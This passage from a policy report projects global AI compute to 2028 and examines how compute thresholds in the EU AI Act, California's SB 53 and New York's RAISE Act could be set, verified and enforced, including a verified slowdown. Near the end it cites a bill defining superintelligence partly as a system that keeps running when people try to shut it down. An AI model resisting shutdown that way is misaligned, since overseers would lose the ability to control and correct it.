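### Where the methods disagree

| Method | Largest site at the end of 2028 (million H100e) | World total at the end of 2028 (million H100e) |
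|---|---|---|
| Trend, doubling every seven months | 17.5 | 400 |
| Announced sites, all on time | 4 to 5 | 130 |
| Announced sites, eight months late | 3.7 | 80 |
| Tightest limit | 5 to 6 (power) | 100 (money) |

The projections based on announced sites and on limits agree fairly well, but the trend projection is three to five times higher than either and almost certainly too high. Growing from 34 million to 400 million H100e in two years would take about 175 gigawatts of new power and nearly $9 trillion. Even if the four largest buyers doubled their spending, the world would reach only about 160 million H100e.

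The trend's figure for the largest site isn't impossible, but some company would have to build an 8-gigawatt campus that nobody has announced, at a cost of about $400 billion. A better central estimate is 4 million H100e, with a reasonable range of 2 to 7 million. The lower end allows for Hyperion opening only in part, and the upper end allows for an unexpectedly large site.

Capacity would then grow much more slowly than in the past two years. It would rise from 1,475,000 to 4 million H100e in 25 months, doubling every 17 months.

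Experts disagree about which limit binds first:

- Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint, and thought that chip production and funding could keep up until 2030. Sightline's report supports them, since it links the delays of 2026 to power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition.
- The people in the industry who spoke to the Financial Times worried more about money. One executive said that lenders were no longer as willing to finance data centres.
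- Epoch AI concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic's plans, that financing was "unlikely to be the immediate blocker" for frontier AI.

These views can be reconciled, partly because different builders face different limits. The largest companies own most of the tracked capacity and can still pay for more, so power limits them first, while smaller builders such as SB Energy and Nscale are limited first by how much they can borrow. The limits calculated above for additions to the world total are also close together: 63 million H100e for money, about 70 million for chips at the slower growth rate and 76 million for American power. Errors in any of them could easily change the order.

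### Public plans for 2028

Europe has the largest set of planned public AI machines. The European Union and its member states are setting up "AI factories", supercomputing centres that give researchers and companies access to AI hardware. IT-Online lists the planned performance of five European installations. The largest, IT4LIA, is planned to reach 82 exaflops for training, or about 10 petaflop/s per chip. Like Solstice's training figure, this is probably a sparse 8-bit speed, so the table divides it by four.

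| Installation | Country | Promised training exaflops | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA | Italy | 82 | 20,500 |
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade | Spain | 20 | 5,000 |
| Blue Swan | Germany | 11 | 2,750 |
| HammerHAI | Germany | 8 | 2,000 |
| Mimer | Sweden | 4 | 1,000 |

Together they come to about 31,000 H100e, or 2% of Colossus 2. All the European systems in Nvidia's total of 800 "AI exaflops" would come to between 100,000 and 200,000 H100e, depending on how the company counted the older chips.

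The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, built jointly with private investors. If the chips were as fast as the GB200, all five together would have 1.25 million H100e, less than Colossus 2 had in November 2026. A gigafactory that isn't under construction by early 2027 is unlikely to open before 2029.

Most of Britain's public AI capacity is in Isambard-AI, which has about 5,400 chips of the H100's generation. In 2025 the government set a goal of expanding public AI capacity twentyfold by 2030, to the equivalent of roughly 108,000 H100s. A new national supercomputer planned for Edinburgh is meant for science in general, not specifically for AI. Fugaku's successor as Japan's flagship will have Nvidia accelerators, which Fugaku lacks, but it isn't due until around 2030.

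In the United States, Lux, Equinox and Horizon will together have about 45,000 H100e. Under the delay rule, Discovery, Mission and Vision open after 2028. Solstice would add at least 250,000 H100e, but it has no date and apparently no funding.

The public share of the world's AI capacity is therefore set to fall. In March 2025, public owners had 180,000 H100e, about 15% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data. The world probably had about 6 million then, so the true share was closer to 3%. Adding the European systems, the three American ones and half of Britain's planned expansion brings the public total to roughly half a million at the end of 2028, or 0.6% of a world total of 80 million. If Solstice and all five gigafactories somehow opened by then, and all their capacity counted as public, the share would be about 2.5%.

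The gap between the largest public and company machines is also widening. El Capitan had 22% of the 16-bit performance of the largest company system in March 2025, and 3% of Colossus 2's in November 2026. It would have about 1% of Hyperion's. Solstice, a public system, could raise that figure to 7% if it is built.

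## Using installation data to set and enforce compute rules

Governments own a small and shrinking share of the world's AI capacity, but they can regulate how companies use the rest. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full statement of the case for doing this through hardware. They point to four properties of computing power:

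- Detectability. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a lot of electricity.
- Excludability. An owner can refuse someone the use of a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy.
- Quantifiability. Chips and operations are easy to count.
- Concentrated supply. A handful of companies dominate the main steps of making AI chips.

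Ownership is also concentrated, with six companies holding 89% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracked in June 2026. A regulator could therefore cover most of the known large sites by dealing with six owners. Capacity is harder to count from outside than the list suggests. Epoch AI had located only about 46% of the world's capacity by December, and its power estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. A government that can demand owners' records would get a much more complete and accurate count.

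### Thresholds on models and on machines

A compute threshold can apply to a model, based on the total FLOP used to train it, or to a machine, based on its speed in FLOP/s. A model threshold imposes duties on the developer, while a machine threshold imposes them on the owner, whatever the machine is doing.

| Rule | Threshold | Applies to | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August |
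| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | 10^26 FLOP | Developers | Not passed |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Developers and owners of clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) summarises the provider's duties: notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess its risks, report incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The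 EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in July, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the duties for the largest models stayed on schedule.

California's law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the National Law Review. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

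New York originally defined large developers by compute. An amendment adopted California's revenue test instead and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In both states, compute now determines whether the law applies to a developer, and revenue determines how much of it applies. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

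There is still no comprehensive federal AI law. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act originally would have barred states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of the bill's two authors published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Because the bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states, passing it would change developers' duties more than which models are covered.

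Only the revoked executive order had a machine threshold. It required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre that had a network faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second for AI training. The order didn't specify a number format, which affects how many chips it takes to reach the threshold. It takes 100,000 H100s or 40,000 GB200s when counting dense 16-bit operations, and half as many when counting 8-bit ones. Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell chips, would be at a quarter of the threshold in 16-bit operations and exactly at it in 4-bit operations. The words "for AI training" probably ruled out counting 4-bit operations, but a future machine threshold should name the format.

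### How the thresholds have aged

When President Biden signed the order in October 2023, no known AI site reached 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Colossus reached that level less than a year later. By June 11, 2026, 25 of the sites in Epoch AI's data had passed 100,000 H100e, which is about the same level, and three more were due to pass it by the end of that month. The number was therefore probably 30 or more by December. At the end of November, Colossus 2 had almost 15 times the threshold capacity.

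This count also depends on definitions. Huawei's site in Horinger has only about 78,000 H100e by the 8-bit measure. But if its chips resemble the average Chinese system in the data of Pilz and colleagues, its 16-bit speed is about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is above the order's reporting threshold. The order also applied only to clusters in one data centre, while Epoch AI adds up buildings that can be kilometres apart, so some of the 25 sites might not have had to report.

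A machine threshold that catches 30 sites is still manageable, since they belong to so few owners. Model thresholds have aged more seriously, because the time a large site needs to cross them has become so short. The next table assumes that one run has the whole machine at 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision:

| Machine | FLOP/s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 10^19 | 29 days | 289 days |
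| Colossus in September 2024 | 10^20 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Solstice (planned) | 2.5 × 10^20 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 × 10^21 | 7 hours | 2.8 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 5 hours | 2 days |
| Hyperion (planned for 2028) | 3.7 × 10^21 | 2 hours | 19 hours |

At the 11% utilisation reported for xAI, Colossus 2 would need a week to reach 10^26 FLOP and Lux almost three years.

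A compute threshold can be set above, at or below the frontier, the level of the most advanced models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold of 10^26 was meant for future models. The EU aimed at the frontier itself, since its Act is concerned with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU threshold is now below the frontier, because Grok 4, released in 2025, took an estimated 50 times as much compute.

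The Commission knows about the problem. Its research arm published a study of compute thresholds in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. There has been no sign of a new figure since. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and may recommend changes.

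Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each threshold will catch:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | – | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

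They start with the total compute used for AI and assume it grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Each size class, with models ten times as large as the one below, receives roughly ten times as much compute in total, so each class has about the same number of models. Finally, they assume the largest run takes between a few percent and half of the year's training compute.

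Installation data allow a rough check on the forecast of 81 models. If the world's 34 million H100e all spent 7% of their time on final runs, the share estimated for OpenAI, they would supply about 3 × 10^28 FLOP a year. That is enough for 300 runs of 10^26 FLOP or 60 the size of Grok 4, so a shortage of hardware is no reason to doubt the forecast. The growth rate is more doubtful, because the announced sites, with delays, imply that world capacity will grow only about 1.5 times a year in 2027 and 2028.

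Other errors lower the forecast. Its dataset includes only notable models, so it misses many smaller ones, which affects the 10^25 count most. Companies that modify someone else's model may also come under the EU rules. Yet some models above the threshold will be outside the law, such as Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe. The EU figure of 165 is therefore a poor estimate of the Commission's workload, although it does indicate that the workload will grow a lot.

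A threshold tied to the largest training run is attractive mainly because it keeps the regulator's workload stable. But a developer can't be sure whether it is covered, because that depends on a rival's training compute, which the rival may keep secret. A fixed number with a compulsory yearly update would avoid this problem. A model can also drop out of the rules when someone trains a bigger one, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. Keeping existing models covered would prevent this.

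### Who reports, and what a regulator can check

Under all the model thresholds, the developer calculates its own training compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only host or deploy other people's models. At Stargate Abilene, the law would therefore place duties on OpenAI, which trains models there, but not on Oracle, which owns the site and could confirm what OpenAI reports.

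California's approach is to have companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence, which government bodies then verify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the state's law, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

A regulator can settle many cases from records of chip use, without access to the model. At full speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million H100e-hours in 16-bit precision, or 14 million in 8-bit. A developer that used less than this in total, across all its suppliers, can't have crossed the threshold. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, the run takes 69 million H100e-hours. If a developer's total is near that figure, the regulator also needs its utilisation logs. For example, a model trained on 20,000 GB200s for 60 days would be just over the threshold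 at 40% utilisation, with 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, but well under it at 30%, with 7.8 × 10^25.

These are the main sources a regulator could use to check a developer's report:

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Owner, location, chips and network | Who rents the chips and what they run |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | The customer's use of other suppliers |
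| Chip location checks | Whether a chip is where its owner claims | Who is using it, perhaps from abroad |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | The type of chip and its use |
| Power data | How heavily the site is working | The type of chip, and often its use |

A register has to include much smaller machines than the 2023 order did. A machine with 32,000 H100e can reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and one with 16,000 can do it in 180. A register that began at 100,000 H100e would have left out both. A cluster of 3,200 H100e can reach the EU's threshold in 90 days. Clusters of that size are common and hard to identify from space, so the Commission has to rely on notifications from developers, backed by records from cloud companies.

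Cloud customer checks are becoming part of American export policy. On November 16, 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A week later, the department put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply such chips to China, and on six other companies in the region. Megaspeed had been a major Nvidia customer, and Commerce agents had already spent months investigating it. Regulators therefore can't tell from a sales record who ends up using the chips.

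Export licences are also a poor measure of installed chips. By May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, about twice the 440,000 installed at Colossus 2 in June, but none of the approved chips had shipped.

Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and members of Congress want to add language from the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. One way to check a chip's location is to time its response to a message. Given the speed of light in fibre, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. Location checks don't stop a developer in Shenzhen from renting a chip in Singapore, so customer checks are needed too.

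### Telling training from serving

Outside observers have the most trouble telling whether a site is training a model or answering customers' questions. This matters because the thresholds for models are based on training compute, while much of a company's capacity may serve users.

Hourly power data should help distinguish a site that only trains models from one that only serves them to customers. In an ordinary training run, all the chips work in step, so the site should draw close to its maximum power day and night, with sudden drops when a fault stops the run. At a site that serves customers, power use should rise and fall with their working day.

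Few large sites are likely to be this simple. Three companies share Colossus 2, and the meter shows only their combined power use. A company can also fill quiet hours with experiments, and batteries can smooth out drops in demand. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers.

Network traffic inside the site is better evidence of training. During training, thousands of chips combine their results at every step, while a model that is only answering questions usually runs on a small group of chips that exchange little data with the others. The operator can see this traffic, but outsiders can't. Sastry and colleagues discuss monitoring that would let a regulator learn about the work on a cluster while protecting the customer's privacy, but they note that some of the methods in their paper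 still need fundamental research.

They also describe a physical alternative, in which manufacturers limit how fast chips can exchange data with each other. Small groups of these chips could still serve customers, but the chips would be poor at large training runs. The limit would be less effective against reinforcement learning and training methods in which groups of chips rarely communicate. It also would not apply to the tens of millions of H100e already installed.

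### Public machines as a policy tool

Even perfect compute records don't show what a model can do, so someone has to test it, and independent testers need hardware. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California for researchers and start-ups, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Testing needs far less hardware than training. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, and a single Lux server has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory. Two servers would hold such a model comfortably, and Lux has 500, so a public machine of this size could run many copies of a frontier model for testing. The obstacle is getting the model, because companies do not share copies of their best models, and researchers who test through the public service see only what any customer sees.

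Public machines are much less useful for training models comparable to the companies' own. The Genesis Mission gets 1.75 million node-hours a year on Lux, which could supply about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That would be enough to train five models at the EU's threshold but none at California's. The large Apertus model, trained on Alps, used two thirds of the EU threshold, and further training for Apertus 1.5 brought the total to about three quarters. Researchers can learn a lot from open models of that size, but they can't assume that a model trained with 100 times as much compute behaves the same way.

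Solstice would change this, since it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. But the government might then be developing frontier models as well as testing and regulating them. State laws would do little to constrain it, because federal agencies are largely beyond the reach of state regulation and a laboratory doesn't have the $500 million in sales needed to count as a large developer. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the possible uses of public compute, and the concentration of power among the risks. They disagree among themselves about which of their options are desirable.

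The way the new machines are paid for creates a further conflict of interest. AMD keeps half of Lux, and Argonne wants Nvidia as the anchor partner for its proposed centre. A laboratory that depends on AI companies as suppliers and paying customers may hesitate to publish a damaging result about one of them. Guaranteeing a block of hours to an independent testing body would reduce this problem and cost little. Ten percent of Lux is 50 servers, which could hold about 25 models with a trillion parameters each at once.

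### Objections to compute rules

Many researchers doubt that training compute is a good measure of danger. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that it is a weak proxy for capability, because better methods reach the same performance with less compute. Its example is Pixelfly, a training technique that kept accuracy on an image recognition test while cutting parameters by 68% on average. The paper also gives the saving in FLOP as 200%, which can't be a literal reduction. GPT-5 is a more relevant example for frontier language models, because OpenAI released it as an improvement on GPT-4.5 even though it probably took less compute to train.

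The usual reply is that a threshold is a first filter that selects models for testing, which then shows which of them are dangerous. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, so the most capable model is still likely to be above the threshold. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for better algorithms, but a regulator would have to estimate the adjustment because no one can measure it from the hardware.

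This reply works for frontier models but not for those behind them. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. What took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 then takes 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, and a developer can reach a capability that once worried legislators without meeting any duty in California. Growth at the frontier is therefore a reason to raise a threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced developers should rise with the largest runs, but one meant to control a specific capability should fall as algorithms improve.

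California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law (text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The 2023 executive order had addressed one such case by setting a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data.

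On paper, California's 10^26 FLOP threshold covers compute spent after the main training run, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But these stages make hardware records harder to interpret, because the hardware time they need depends on utilisation. At 10% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning takes about 280 million H100e-hours, four times as many as at 40%. The training total also doesn't include the compute a finished model uses while working on a problem, which can improve its answers too.

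A developer could avoid a machine threshold by spreading a run over several sites. Four sites of 90,000 H100e would each have been below the 2023 order's threshold, but together they could reach 10^26 FLOP in eight days if the connections between them were good enough. Adding up capacity by customer instead of by site would fix this, but it again requires records from every owner. A model threshold doesn't have this weakness, since the FLOP count is the same wherever the chips are.

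Secrecy limits these uses of installation data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* notes that most well-known commercial developers don't publish their training compute. Confidential reports to a regulator would solve part of the problem, but a register of who has which chips and where would be valuable to rivals and foreign intelligence services if it leaked. Sastry and colleagues list such leaks among the risks, along with threats to personal privacy. Their suggested guardrails include exempting small-scale and non-AI computing and regularly reviewing which hardware the rules cover.

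The evidence on cost is thin on both sides. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it has little bearing on compute thresholds. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has argued that inconsistent rules weigh most heavily on small businesses. But few small businesses will come near 10^26 FLOP, since one such training run costs about $140 million at an assumed $2 per H100e-hour. A run at the EU's threshold costs a tenth of that, so the objection has more force there.

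### What a verified slowdown would need

Two American bills would go further than reporting. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both bills.

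How easily anyone could verify a slowdown depends on what has to stop. A freeze on new data centres would be the easiest to check, because construction takes a year or more and shows up in satellite images and permits. But owners could still add computing capacity at existing sites by replacing the chips. The chips planned for Hyperion provide almost twice as many H100e per megawatt as those in Colossus 2, so an upgrade like this could nearly double a site's capacity with little visible change outside. Inspectors would also need records of chip deliveries to detect it.

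A pause in training is much harder to verify. Colossus 2 can perform 10^26 FLOP in two days, far less than the usual interval between satellite images. Its power use might not fall during a pause either, because customers would use the idle chips. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 became known because the company announced them. To confirm such a pause, inspectors would need continuous logs from inside each site, showing which customer used which chips and whether large groups of chips were exchanging data as they do in training.

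Enforcers of a pause would also need a nearly complete list of sites. About 18 million H100e were outside Epoch AI's tracked sites in early December, and a developer could do a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 of them, or 0.2%. Enforcers would have to use chip makers' sales records to find the missing sites, because images don't reveal chips in ordinary-looking buildings. If the pause were international, they would also need these records for China, where public data are worst.

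The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when people try to shut it down. Inspectors cannot determine this by counting chips. To verify a pause, they would need a measurable limit, such as a maximum training compute per model or number of chips per run, and that limit would have to change as algorithms improve.

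An emergency order against one developer would be easier to enforce than a general pause, because the government would need records only from that company and its suppliers. Anthropic's suppliers include Amazon and SpaceX, which own sites it uses. But the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary restrict a developer's internal use of a model, which would be harder to enforce. The same chips can serve the same model to customers and to the company's own researchers, and the government could tell these uses apart only from the developer's logs.
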